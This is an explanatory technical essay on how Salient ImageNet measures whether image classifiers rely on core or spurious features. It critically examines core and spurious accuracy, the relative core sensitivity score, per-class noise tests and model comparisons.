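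Even with the right divisors, the two averages cover different sets of classes. Only 90 of the 232 classes have both core and spurious features and contribute to both averages. Another 139 contribute only to spurious accuracy, and three only to core accuracy. If the 139 classes are easier to recognise or more tolerant of noise, the average spurious accuracy will be higher for that reason alone. A program that follows the original definitions can avoid this by also reporting both averages for the 90 shared classes, although the pictures within each class will still differ.

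## The revised definitions and the correction for robustness to noise

When Singla and colleagues extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes in March 2022, they replaced the original definitions of core and spurious accuracy because they had found three faults in the old comparison. They also added a score, relative core sensitivity, because some networks tolerate noise much better than others and the two accuracies alone don't account for this.

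### Three faults in the original comparison

The original procedure measures core and spurious accuracy on different pictures. In the extended dataset, 357 classes have at least one spurious feature and could contribute to core accuracy, while 985 have at least one core feature and could contribute to spurious accuracy. The table uses invented numbers for one classifier to show how this can mislead.

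| | Pictures with a spurious mask | Pictures with a core mask |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97% | 90% |
| Where the noise goes | Spurious regions | Core regions |
| Accuracy under noise | 85% (core accuracy) | 80% (spurious accuracy) |
| Accuracy drop | 12 points | 10 points |

Noise on the surroundings lowers accuracy by 12 points and noise on the object by 10, which suggests that the classifier relies more on the surroundings. The core-spurious gap of +5 points suggests the reverse, but it is positive only because the classifier was already 7 points more accurate without noise on the pictures with a spurious mask than on those with a core mask. In the extended dataset, the two accuracies also cover different classes, because 643 of the 985 classes with a core feature have no spurious one.

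Spurious masks are also less reliable than core masks, since a smaller share of the spurious pairs passed the workers' check. If a mask meant for water covers the bank or the bird, the core accuracy is hard to interpret.

Finally, core and spurious masks can overlap, so noise meant for the surroundings can also fall on the bird. Even a classifier that ignored the surroundings would then lose core accuracy and seem to depend on them.

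### One mask and its complement

The repair uses only core masks. DC(i) is the set of pictures of class i that have at least one core mask. For each picture in this set, the program does the following.

1. Merge the picture's core masks by taking the largest value at each pixel, as before. This gives the mask c.
2. Widen c by a step called dilation, which gives the dilated core mask, c̃.
3. Subtract c̃ from 1 at every pixel. The result, 1 − c̃, is the complement, and it takes the place of the spurious mask.
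4. Add noise through the complement and record whether the classifier is right. The share of right answers is the core accuracy.
5. Add noise through c̃ to the same picture and record the answer again. The share of right answers is the spurious accuracy.

The noisy picture is x + σ(z ⊙ (1 − c̃)) for core accuracy and x + σ(z ⊙ c̃) for spurious accuracy. Singla and colleagues set σ to 0.25 throughout.

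They added dilation because the merged core masks often missed part of the object. One round replaces each value in the mask with the largest value in a small square window around it:

dil(m)(p, q) = max of m(p + u, q + v) over all u and v from −k to k

With k = 2, the window is 5 by 5 pixels, and each round spreads high values two pixels further in every direction. Singla and colleagues run 15 rounds, which spreads high values 30 pixels and gives the same result as taking a single maximum over a window of 61 by 61 pixels.

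The next table shows one round of dilation on an invented strip of eight pixels. The window is three pixels wide to keep the strip short.

| Step | Values along the strip |
|---|---|
| Merged core mask | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Dilated core mask | 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| Complement | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 1, 1 |
| Noise for core accuracy | 0.25, 0.2, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.175, 0.25, 0.25 |
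| Noise for spurious accuracy | 0, 0.05, 0.225, 0.225, 0.225, 0.075, 0, 0 |

The two noise levels add up to σ at every pixel. A pixel with a dilated value of 0.5 still gets half-strength noise in both tests, but no pixel can get strong noise in both, as could happen when each kind of mask had its own maximum.

Both tests now use the same pictures, so clean accuracy is the same for both and cancels out of the gap. The gap equals the drop from core noise minus the drop from spurious noise, and the contradiction in the invented example can't occur.

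Singla and Feizi had conceded that their core accuracy was incomplete, and the revision also addresses this. The complement covers everything outside the dilated core mask, so it includes the spurious features there whether or not anyone has identified them. The revision makes core accuracy available for 985 classes instead of 357.

### What the new masks give up

The original masks could separate the water from the reeds, but the complement combines water, reeds, sky and any boats into one region. If accuracy falls, the classifier uses something in that region, but the result doesn't show what. Identifying it still requires the single-feature test, which Singla and colleagues run in an appendix using the old spurious masks.

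Context near the object now counts as core. Every activation map reaches 1 somewhere, so after dilation every core mask contains a 61 by 61 pixel square of 1s, unless the peak is near the edge of the picture. That square covers about 7% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, however small the object is. If the object is a bee 30 pixels across, about three-quarters of the square is flower or leaf.

Dilating the core mask favours classifiers that rely on nearby context. Suppose a classifier recognises drakes by the ripples around the bird. Noise on the complement of the dilated mask leaves the ripples intact, so core accuracy stays high. Noise on the dilated mask covers the ripples along with the bird, so spurious accuracy falls. A classifier that uses only the bird would show the same pattern. Singla and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they discuss using the masks for training, where they leave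 out dilation.

Missing core masks cause the opposite error. The cutoff at the top 65 pictures still applies in the revised test, so a picture may have a mask for the head but none for the wing. An unmasked wing received no noise in either test under the original rules, but the revised rules assign any part of it that dilation doesn't reach to the complement. A classifier that uses the wing then loses core accuracy, even though the wing is part of the bird. Which error is larger probably varies with the class, because extra context should matter most for small objects and missing parts for large ones.

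The test includes a picture only if it is among the 65 that most activate some core feature of its class, so the pictures usually show at least one part of the object clearly. This tends to exclude pictures with a strong spurious feature and a barely visible object, where a classifier may depend most on the surroundings. The test also excludes the 15 classes without a core feature.

### Relative core sensitivity

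Even with matching pictures, the core-spurious gap is hard to compare between models. The ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues tested has a core accuracy of 84.47% and a spurious accuracy of 57.59%, a gap of 26.88 points. They also tested DeiT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that divides the picture into patches and lets distant patches influence one another). It has a core accuracy of 94.62% and a spurious accuracy of 91.61%, a gap of 3.01 points. DeiT-B/16 may rely less on the object, or noise may have little effect on its accuracy wherever the noise falls.

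Relative core sensitivity (RCS) divides the gap by the largest gap that the model could have had, given how well it did overall. Let C be the core accuracy and S the spurious accuracy, both written as fractions between 0 and 1, and let a be their mean:

a = (C + S) / 2

Singla and colleagues use a as a stand-in for the model's general robustness to noise. For a fixed a, raising C by one point means lowering S by one point, which widens the gap C − S by two points. The gap is largest when C reaches 1 or S reaches 0.

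- If a is below one half, S reaches 0 first. C is then 2a, and so is the gap.
- If a is above one half, C reaches 1 first. S is then 2a − 1, and the gap is 2(1 − a).

In both cases the largest gap is the smaller of 2a and 2(1 − a), which gives the definition:

RCS = (C − S) / (2 min(a, 1 − a))

Since 2a equals C + S, the formula takes a simpler form on each side of one half:

RCS = (C − S) / (C + S) when a is below one half

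RCS = (C − S) / (2 − C − S) when a is above one half

The second form is easier to understand in terms of error rates, which are 1 − C with noise on the surroundings and 1 − S with noise on the core. The denominator is the sum of the two error rates, and the numerator is their difference. When the mean of C and S is above one half, RCS therefore depends only on the ratio of the error rate with noise on the core to the error rate with noise on the surroundings. When the mean is below one half, RCS depends only on the ratio of C to S. Of the 42 models that Singla and colleagues tested, 39 have a mean above one half.

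RCS ranges from −1 to 1 (−100% to 100%). A value of 0 means that noise lowers accuracy equally in both regions, and a negative value means that noise on the surroundings lowers it more. RCS is undefined only when both accuracies are 0 or both are 1, because the largest possible gap between them is then zero.

The formula came from an earlier measure called relative foreground sensitivity. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) computed this measure from hand-drawn object masks.

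For ResNet-50, the accuracies sum to 142.06%, so the largest possible gap is 200 − 142.06 = 57.94 points. The actual gap of 26.88 points is 46.4% of that. For DeiT-B/16, the largest possible gap is 200 − 186.23 = 13.77 points, and the actual gap of 3.01 points is 21.9% of that. The correction narrows the difference between the two models from a factor of about nine in the raw gap to a factor of about two in RCS. DeiT-B/16 still depends less on the object by this measure, so its tolerance of noise does not explain the whole difference.

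### A weak model with a high score

ViT-T/16 is a very small vision transformer. Its core accuracy is 36.81% and its spurious accuracy is 11.73%, both the lowest among the 42 models. The mean of the two is below one half, so RCS is 25.08 / 48.54, or 51.7%. This is the fourth highest RCS of all the models and higher than ResNet-50's.

| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B/16 | ViT-T/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.22% | 95.76% | 61.06% |
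| Core accuracy | 84.47% | 94.62% | 36.81% |
| Spurious accuracy | 57.59% | 91.61% | 11.73% |
| Core-spurious gap | 26.88 points | 3.01 points | 25.08 points |
| Largest possible gap | 57.94 points | 13.77 points | 48.54 points |
| RCS | 46.4% | 21.9% | 51.7% |

Noise on the surroundings lowers ViT-T/16's accuracy by about 24 points, a loss of two-fifths of its correct answers. The same noise lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by less than 8 points. ResNet-50 is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants a classifier that keeps working when the surroundings change, despite its lower RCS.

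ViT-T/16's RCS correctly reflects that noise on the core hurts the model more than noise on the surroundings. The model classifies about three times as many images correctly with the core intact as with the surroundings intact. But RCS is a ratio, so it can be high even when both accuracies are poor. A model with a core accuracy of 2% and a spurious accuracy of 1% gets an RCS of 33%, as does a model with accuracies of 99% and 98%.

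The same thing can happen with two networks of the same design. Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the extended dataset's training pictures, without the random crops and other alterations that usually improve accuracy. Over four runs, it averaged a core accuracy of 52.02%, a spurious accuracy of 12.12% and an RCS of 62.4%. The ready-made ResNet-50 has a core accuracy 32 points higher and an RCS 16 points lower. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the ready-made network had already trained on the test pictures, but it would be odd to conclude from the RCS that the less accurate network is more dependable.

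### Whether the mean measures robustness

The correction is only as good as the mean's claim to represent general robustness. Let A be the clean accuracy, and let L be the total loss, meaning the drop from spurious noise plus the drop from core noise. Then

a = A − L / 2

If A stays fixed, the mean depends only on the total loss, not on how the loss divides between core and surroundings. This is an advantage, because a correction for robustness shouldn't depend on the preference that the score is meant to detect.

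But A varies between models. The formula for RCS doesn't include clean accuracy, but clean accuracy affects the mean, so a model can have a low mean just because it is a poor classifier. The mean of ViT-T/16 is 24.27%, 75.73 points short of perfect. About 39 of those points are errors it makes without noise, and only about 37 come from the noise. For DeiT-B/16, errors on clean images make up more than three-fifths of the shortfall.

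The largest possible gap assumes that any model could reach a core accuracy of 100%. DeiT-B/16 classifies 95.76% of the clean pictures correctly, so it is unlikely to classify all of them correctly once noise covers the surroundings. If clean accuracy, A, is used as the maximum instead, the largest gap is the smaller of 2a and 2(A − a). The scores then become 63% for ResNet-50, 57% for DeiT-B/16 and 52% for ViT-T/16. The wide difference between the first two nearly disappears, and ViT-T/16 falls from first place to last.

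This alternative has a serious problem, because it can give a score above 100% to a model whose core accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy. Four of the 42 models fit this description, perhaps because noise on the surroundings hides distracting objects. One of them, the convolutional network EfficientNet-B4, has a core accuracy of 91.16% and a clean accuracy of 87.18%. Its largest possible gap under the new ceiling would be 0.88 points, but its actual gap is 8.84 points, which gives a score of about 1,000%. The ceiling of 100% is unrealistic for most models, but no model can exceed it. The choice of ceiling still changes the order of the three models in the table, so a moderate difference in RCS between models with different clean accuracies is weak evidence about what they rely on.

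Moayeri and colleagues avoided most of this problem by making clean accuracy similar across models. They kept each network's internal weights fixed and trained a new final layer to sort images into ten broad classes, after which every model was more than 90% accurate. Singla and colleagues object that a new final layer changes how the network weighs its features, and that some core features may become unnecessary when the classes are so broad. They tested the models unaltered, so their study doesn't control for clean accuracy, which ranges from 61% to 96%.

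Redundant features are another difficulty. If a classifier loses little accuracy in either test because it can use the bird or the pond, its mean accuracy over the two tests will be high, and it will count as robust to noise under the formula even if noise over the whole picture would make it fail. A third test with noise everywhere would measure robustness more directly, because it leaves no intact region for the classifier to use. It would also be easy to run, since it needs no mask.

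### Using the score

RCS is very sensitive to small changes in core or spurious accuracy when both are high. If DeiT-B/16's spurious accuracy were one percentage point lower, its RCS would rise from 21.9% to 27.1%. The same change would raise ResNet-50's RCS by less than one point. The test uses enough images that randomness in the noise should matter little, but a consistent one-point error, for example from badly placed masks, would noticeably change the RCS of any highly accurate model.

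Singla and colleagues average the accuracies over classes before computing RCS, and this order also affects the score. Suppose one class has a core accuracy of 100% and a spurious accuracy of 90%, and another has 60% and 50%. Their separate RCS scores are 100% and 11%, which average to 56%, but the score computed from the average accuracies is 20%. Averaging first prevents a class with very few errors from dominating the result. However, a model that relies on the object for half its classes and on the surroundings for the other half can score close to 0, because the differences between core and spurious accuracy cancel each other out.

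Accuracy on a single image can only be 0 or 1. To compute relative foreground sensitivity for one image, Moayeri and colleagues therefore replace the two accuracies with the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct class under each kind of noise. The rest of the formula stays the same.

Later users of RCS tend to report it together with plain accuracy, which Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) call standard practice for the dataset in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. When they trained a network on six classes with a penalty for sensitivity to the spurious regions, RCS rose from 47.9% to 52.5%, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3%. RCS alone would have made this look like an improvement. On the Hard ImageNet benchmark, Moayeri and colleagues report relative foreground sensitivity alongside tests that remove parts of the picture and a measure of how well heatmaps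 match the object.

Each RCS value is also measured at a particular noise level. Moayeri and colleagues used seven levels, from about 0.12 to 0.82 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, with ten random draws at each. As the noise increased, relative foreground sensitivity stayed roughly constant for ResNets but rose for transformers. The revised test uses a single level of 0.25, near the weak end of that range, where transformers sometimes scored below ResNets. Stronger noise could therefore change how the two kinds of network compare.

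## Reading the accuracy drops for a single class

An average over hundreds of classes can hide a class for which a network depends heavily on the object's surroundings. To find such classes, Singla and Feizi tested one feature at a time. They added noise (σ = 0.25) only to the region covered by the feature's mask in each of its 65 images, then measured how far accuracy fell. Unless another network is named, the results below are from 2021 and describe an ordinary ResNet-50.

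### Drake and band aid

Of the five features selected for the class "drake", three are core and two are spurious. The table gives the accuracy drop for each, in percentage points, at two noise levels. The feature numbers identify units of the robust model.

| Feature | Drop at σ = 0.25 | Drop at σ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Core, unit 736 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Core, unit 1113 | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| Core, unit 1339 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
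| Spurious, unit 925 | 41.5 | 72.3 |
| Spurious, unit 341 | 46.2 | 86.2 |

With noise on the region that activates unit 925, the network classifies at most 58.5% of the 65 drake test pictures correctly, because its accuracy drops by 41.5 points and can't start above 100%. Subtracting 41.5 from the network's 95.4% accuracy without noise wouldn't give the exact figure, since the 95.4% covers all the training pictures of the class, about 1,300.

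Singla and Feizi conclude that the network relies mostly on spurious features, such as water, for this class. The large drops are good evidence that the network uses the surroundings, but the small drops are weaker evidence that it makes little use of the bird, because it may recognise the drake from the parts that stay intact.

Fingers have a similar effect for the class "band aid". Noise on them lowers accuracy by 41.5 points, and noise on another spurious feature of the class lowers it by 43.1. Noise on the one core feature that Singla and Feizi show for comparison lowers it by 6.2.

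Other classes show that a network may not depend on a feature that workers labelled spurious. Unit 925, which seems to respond to water, is also spurious for several other animals. Noise on this feature lowers accuracy by 27.7 points for the hippopotamus, but by only 4.6 for the black swan and 3.1 for the American coot and the red-breasted merganser. The merganser is a duck, like the drake, so it isn't obvious in advance which classes depend on the water.

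The robust model's ranking of features is not a reliable guide to the size of the drop either. Its most important feature for "bullet train" is spurious, but adding noise to it lowers the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.5 points. For "sandbar", adding noise to a spurious feature ranked fifth lowers accuracy by 60 points.

### How precise a drop is

Each picture accounts for 1.54 percentage points of accuracy, so the drop of 41.5 points for the drake means 27 fewer pictures classified correctly, and the drop of 4.6 points means three fewer.

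Another 65 pictures of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. If the network's true accuracy on such pictures is p, the accuracy measured on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8 and n = 65, this is about 5 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to 90%. The formula is for a random sample, but these pictures are the ones with the highest activations, so the standard error is only a rough guide.

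An accuracy drop is a paired comparison, because it uses the same 65 pictures with and without noise. Pictures that the network gets right both times, or wrong both times, don't affect it. If b pictures change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, then

drop = (b − c) / n

standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If noise on the water changes 27 drake pictures from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the standard error of the accuracy drop is 6.1 points. For a core drop of three pictures, it is 2.6 points.

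Testing the same feature at two noise levels, or on two networks, is also a paired comparison. A comparison between a core feature and a spurious one is at best partly paired, because the two features' top 65 pictures may overlap only slightly. A comparison between two classes is never paired. Treating the two drake drops as independent gives their difference a standard error of √(6.1² + 2.6²), or about 6.6 points. The 36.9-point difference is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of pictures.

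Using different pictures for each unit also affects what the comparison means. The drake pictures that most activate a water unit probably show a lot of water and often a small bird, while those that most activate a head unit are more likely to be close-ups. The network may rely on the water in the first kind of picture and on the bird in the second.

### The count of 34 classes

Of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature, Singla and Feizi found 34 in which the accuracy drop for some spurious feature was at least 20 points larger than the drop for some core feature. Only the 90 classes with both kinds of feature could meet this condition.

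The word "some" makes the condition fairly easy to meet, because it allows a comparison between the most damaging spurious feature and the least damaging core feature. A class with one spurious feature and four core features has four pairs that could meet the condition, and a class with two and three has six. Suppose a class has accuracy drops of 2, 10, 25 and 30 points for its core features and 22 points for its only spurious feature. The class meets the condition because 22 is 20 more than 2, even though two of the core features have larger drops than the spurious one.

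Chance inflates the count further. If all four core features of a class had a true drop of 20 points, measured with a standard error of 5, the smallest of the four measured drops would be about 15 points on average. A gap of 20 points would still rarely arise from chance alone, so most of the 34 classes probably have features whose effects differ. But the effects can differ for reasons unrelated to whether the features are core or spurious, such as the size of their masks.

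Singla and Feizi don't report how many classes have a core feature where noise lowers accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some spurious feature. That number would help show how much the choice of pairs matters. It may not be small, since the drops from core and spurious noise are similar when averaged over classes.

A stricter rule would require the accuracy drop for every spurious feature of a class to be at least 20 points larger than the drop for every core feature. Drake passes easily, because the smaller of its spurious drops is 41.5 points and its largest core drop is 4.6. The pairs that Singla and Feizi show for ostrich and oystercatcher only just meet even the looser condition. Each gap is exactly 20 points, or 13 pictures, so a gap one picture smaller would have missed the threshold.

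### How the noise level changes the result

An accuracy drop is measured at one noise level, σ, and can change quickly as σ changes. For ostrich, noise on the spurious feature lowers accuracy by 20 points at σ = 0.25 and by 32.3 points at σ = 0.35. For the brambling, a small finch, it lowers accuracy by 33.8 points at σ = 0.25 and by 93.8 points at σ = 0.6, where the network gets almost every picture wrong.

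Singla and Feizi also compared "triumphal arch" and "ostrich" at much higher noise levels, using one of the four networks in their main comparison. Without noise, the network classified every test picture of both classes correctly. With noise at σ = 2 on the spurious regions, core accuracy was still about 40% for the arch but almost 0% for the ostrich. They take this as evidence that clean accuracy alone does not reliably measure how a model will perform in the real world.

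That conclusion is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the network relies more on the surroundings of ostriches than on those of arches. The spurious masks for ostrich may simply cover more of the picture. Noise at σ = 2 also disturbs the image differently from noise at σ = 0.25. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it pushes about four-fifths of mid-grey values below black or above white wherever the mask equals 1. This destroys most of the region's content, so the test becomes similar to painting over the region, which Singla and Feizi wanted to avoid.

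More noise doesn't always lower accuracy. For "wok", raising σ from 0.25 to 0.4 on the spurious feature shrinks the accuracy drop from 46.2 to 43.1 points, but this difference is only two pictures and could easily be chance. For "titi", a South American monkey, noise at σ = 0.4 on a core feature raises accuracy by 12.3 points. The network classifies only 58.7% of titi pictures correctly without noise, so there are many wrong answers that noise can change. The increase shows that the answers depend on the noised region, but it doesn't show that the network was using the region to recognise the monkey.

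### Matching the amount of noise

Two features tested at the same σ can receive very different amounts of noise, because a larger mask adds noise to more of the picture. Singla and Feizi measure the amount by its l2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. At σ = 0.25, the average size for the brambling is 25.3 with noise on a core feature and 50.0 with noise on the spurious one. Full-strength noise over an entire picture of 224 by 224 pixels would have a size of about 97, so the brambling figures are equivalent to full-strength noise over roughly 7% and 27% of such a picture.

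To check whether this imbalance explains their results, Singla and Feizi raised σ for the feature that had received less noise. They tried values from 0.30 to 0.60 in steps of 0.05 and chose the lowest at which the average size was similar to the other feature's, or slightly larger. They report results for 15 of the 34 classes in an appendix. In 14 of these, the core feature had received less noise and needed a higher σ. In the other, band aid, the two sizes were already close.

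The table gives each accuracy drop in percentage points, with the average size of the noise in brackets. A plus sign means accuracy rose. The last column is the spurious drop minus the core drop after matching. For drake, the table uses the less damaging spurious feature and the core feature with the largest accuracy drop at σ = 0.25.

| Class | Spurious, σ = 0.25 | Core, σ = 0.25 | Core, noise matched | Matched σ | Difference |
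|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titi | 38.5 (50.6) | 1.5 (34.7) | +12.3 (52.0) | 0.40 | 50.8 |
| Wok | 46.2 (49.0) | 1.5 (34.2) | 3.1 (51.4) | 0.40 | 43.1 |
| Band aid | 43.1 (41.2) | 6.2 (42.6) | 6.2 (42.6) | 0.25 | 36.9 |
| Ringlet | 36.9 (53.2) | 0.0 (41.9) | 7.7 (55.8) | 0.35 | 29.2 |
| Projectile | 23.1 (56.2) | +9.2 (34.2) | +6.2 (56.6) | 0.45 | 29.2 |
| Lycaenid | 43.1 (51.5) | 3.1 (36.6) | 16.9 (54.0) | 0.40 | 26.2 |
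| Drake | 41.5 (47.5) | 4.6 (32.9) | 16.9 (54.7) | 0.45 | 24.6 |
| Proboscis monkey | 32.3 (51.1) | 6.2 (37.9) | 15.4 (50.7) | 0.35 | 16.9 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 (47.7) | 0.0 (35.8) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.35 | 13.8 |
| Brambling | 33.8 (50.0) | 1.5 (25.3) | 21.5 (51.4) | 0.60 | 12.3 |
| Oystercatcher | 21.5 (51.2) | 1.5 (28.9) | 12.3 (52.0) | 0.50 | 9.2 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 (48.7) | 4.6 (29.2) | 29.2 (48.2) | 0.45 | −1.5 |
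| Coucal | 27.7 (54.9) | 0.0 (30.6) | 41.5 (54.3) | 0.50 | −13.8 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 (53.5) | 0.0 (33.5) | 38.5 (54.7) | 0.45 | −16.9 |
| House finch | 24.6 (49.5) | 3.1 (33.2) | 60.0 (49.5) | 0.40 | −35.4 |

Singla and Feizi summarise the matched results as "similar trends", but the counts in their figure captions are less uniform. The spurious feature still causes a clearly larger accuracy drop in 11 of the 15 classes, although the gap is usually smaller than before. The two drops differ by only one picture for bulbul, and the core feature now causes the larger drop for coucal, jacamar and house finch.

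Sampling error makes some of these differences uncertain. If noise rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one and the two drops in each row are independent, the difference exceeds two standard errors in nine of the 11 classes. For brambling and oystercatcher, it is about one and a half standard errors. Among the three reversals, the difference exceeds two standard errors for house finch and jacamar, but not for coucal.

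The house finch result may also contain a copying error. The captions give a drop of 60.0 points at σ = 0.4 for both its core and its spurious feature. If the core figure is correct, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.4 increased that feature's drop from 3.1 to 60 points, a much steeper rise than for any other core feature in the table. The two drops could be equal by coincidence, but this reversal needs checking before anyone relies on it.

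We can't tell from these 15 classes how often the spurious drop exceeds the core drop across ImageNet. All 15 come from the 34 classes that had a gap of at least 20 points at σ = 0.25, and Singla and Feizi don't explain how they chose them. Selecting for a large gap also favours classes whose spurious mask happens to be large or whose spurious drop happens to be overestimated.

The noise sizes suggest that Singla and Feizi's program clips the noisy pictures to the range from black to white, a step the noise formula doesn't specify. Clipping would be natural with pixel values between 0 and 1. Without it, the size of the noise would grow in proportion to σ. For the brambling's core feature, σ rises by a factor of 2.4 but the size only by a factor of 2.0, and the other features show the same pattern.

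### Why neither comparison is neutral

Suppose a bird's head fills 5% of a picture and the water fills 20%, and both masks equal 1 throughout their regions. At the same σ, each pixel of the head is as noisy as each pixel of the water, but the total squared noise is four times as large on the water. If the network is sensitive to noise itself, noise on the water will reduce accuracy more, even if the network does not use the water.

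Ignoring clipping, matching the total size of the noise means doubling σ on the head from 0.25 to 0.5. The noise on the head then has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, which may make the head unrecognisable while the water remains easy to recognise. In that case, a larger drop from noise on the head wouldn't show that the network relies more on the head than on the water. In 14 of the 15 classes, matching raises the core σ to between 0.35 and 0.6, above the level that Singla and Feizi chose to keep the content recognisable.

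Heavy damage to a small region can also introduce misleading patterns. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) cites a finding that ResNets become more likely to predict "maze" or "crossword" when random patches of 16 by 16 pixels are masked out. Strong noise with soft edges differs from a missing square, but it can also look unlike anything in the training images. Some of the drop in core accuracy at a high σ may therefore come from patterns the noise introduces.

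The choice between the two comparisons can change which feature shows the larger drop. When Singla and Feizi add noise at σ = 0.5 to each feature of the coucal, accuracy drops by 41.5 points for the core feature and 92.3 for the spurious one. When they match the size of the noise instead, with the spurious feature at σ = 0.25, its drop is 27.7 points, less than the core feature's.

The size of a spurious region may also affect how much a network learns to rely on it. Moayeri and colleagues found that the objects in *Hard ImageNet* fill much less of their pictures and are less centred than those in RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures sorted into ten broad classes, and they argue that this leads models to rely more on spurious features. If a network learned to use water partly because the water covered a large area, adjusting for that area would remove some of the dependence that the test is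 supposed to measure.

The result is more convincing when it holds both at the same σ and with the total noise matched, because the first comparison tends to make the larger region look more important and the second the smaller one. In ten of the 15 classes, the spurious feature has the larger noise size at σ = 0.25, but adding noise to it still lowers accuracy more after matching, so the extra noise doesn't explain the whole gap. Band aid needs no adjustment because its core feature already receives slightly more noise than the spurious one, yet accuracy falls by 6.2 points for the core feature and 43.1 for the spurious one. For bulbul, coucal, jacamar and house finch, the feature with the larger drop changes with how the noise is set, so these tests don't establish which one the network relies on more.

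## Comparing models, and training them to raise core accuracy

Averaging core and spurious accuracy over classes lets researchers compare whole networks. Singla and Feizi did this in 2021 for four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7), which scan a picture with small filters that respond to local patterns. At every noise level, noise on the spurious regions lowered accuracy by about as much as noise on the core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks don't distinguish between the two kinds of region when choosing a class. They partly expected this, because standard training supplies only the class label, which doesn't show which region matters.

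A year later, Singla and colleagues got a different result with the revised test. At σ = 0.25, ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points of accuracy when the noise fell outside the core and 34.6 points when it fell on the core. The two studies' results probably differ because the test changed, since both used ordinary ResNet-50s.

Two of the changes made the surroundings matter less. Core accuracy is no longer measured on images chosen for a strong spurious feature, such as drakes on a wide stretch of water, and most of the classes it covers have no known spurious feature. Dilation also widened the gap between core and spurious accuracy by lowering spurious accuracy, since it spreads the core noise over more of the object and its edges.

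One change worked in the opposite direction, because the complement of the core mask usually covers more of the picture than the old spurious masks did, which should increase the accuracy lost when noise is added to the surroundings. Singla and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the size of each effect is unknown. The equal drops of 2021 were measured on pictures and classes selected partly for a strong spurious feature, so they don't show that ResNet-50 depends equally on the object and its surroundings in most photographs.

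### Forty-two networks

Singla and colleagues ran the revised test on 22 convolutional networks and 20 transformers, all from 2022 or earlier. Four of the 42 came from CLIP, which trains a network to match pictures with their captions. CLIP networks can classify "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing a picture with short captions that name each class and picking the class that matches best.

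The table gives the mean RCS for several groups. The accuracy drops, in percentage points, are averages of the published figures for the individual networks.

| Networks | Number | Drop, noise outside the core | Drop, noise on the core | Mean RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 22 | 5.5 | 30.3 | 41% |
| Transformers | 20 | 5.6 | 16.1 | 23% |
| Zero-shot CLIP transformers | 2 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 12% and 14% |
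| Standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 2 | 7.2 | 35.9 | 44% |
| The same two designs after adversarial training | 4 | 7.8 | 35.4 | 38% |

Noise outside the core lowers accuracy by about 5.5 points for both transformers and convolutional networks, but when noise covers the object, transformers lose about half as much accuracy as convolutional networks do. This gives transformers a lower RCS, from which Singla and colleagues conclude that they rely more on spurious features. The lower RCS may mean that transformers use the surroundings to make up for a degraded object, but it may also mean that they are better at recognising an object through noise. The test can't separate these explanations, because either ability would help a transformer keep its accuracy when the object is noisy.

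Results for single features also complicate the ranking. In an appendix, Singla and colleagues report the drop for 23 spurious background features on four networks, using the original spurious masks. ResNet-50 loses 44 points on average, and ViT-B/32, a transformer, loses 15. ResNet-50 loses more on every feature, although its RCS is 46% and ViT-B/32's is only 18%. The selection may have favoured features ResNet-50 depends on, since it loses at least 20 points on each.

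CLIP's version of ViT-B/32 has a similar design but loses 43 points on the same features, almost as many as ResNet-50. For the three-toed sloth, adding noise to one background feature reduces the CLIP model's accuracy from 67.7% to zero, while the ordinary ViT-B/32 loses only 4.6 points. Training therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between convolutions and patches.

Results from self-supervised networks support this. The self-supervised methods DINO and MoCo-v3 train a network on images without labels, then add a final layer trained with labels. ResNets and transformers trained this way have similar RCS values. Compared with ordinary training, self-supervision lowers RCS by about 15 points in ResNets and raises it by about 10 in transformers.

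Singla and colleagues conjecture that transformers may score low because they lack the built-in preference for local patterns that convolutions provide. They also conjecture that heavy data augmentation may contribute, since randomly altering the training pictures can damage the object and leave the network to learn from the object's surroundings. Doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels also lowered the average RCS of the original vision transformers from 29% to 19%.

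Singla and colleagues conjecture that text captions give CLIP's transformers another source of spurious associations. The transformers' clean accuracy of only 73% to 77% explains only part of their low RCS, which counts errors made without noise. If clean accuracy replaces 100% as the ceiling for core accuracy, their scores rise to about 38% and 42%, still well below ResNet-50's 63%.

### Equal accuracy, different core accuracy

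Networks with almost the same clean accuracy can differ widely in core accuracy. Singla and colleagues give the example of EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, both convolutional. The table also includes ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a small transformer.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.18% | 91.16% | 82.32% | 33.3% |
| Inception-V4 | 87.55% | 81.93% | 67.70% | 28.3% |
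| ResNet-50 | 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 46.4% |
| Swin-T | 92.19% | 91.45% | 86.33% | 23.1% |

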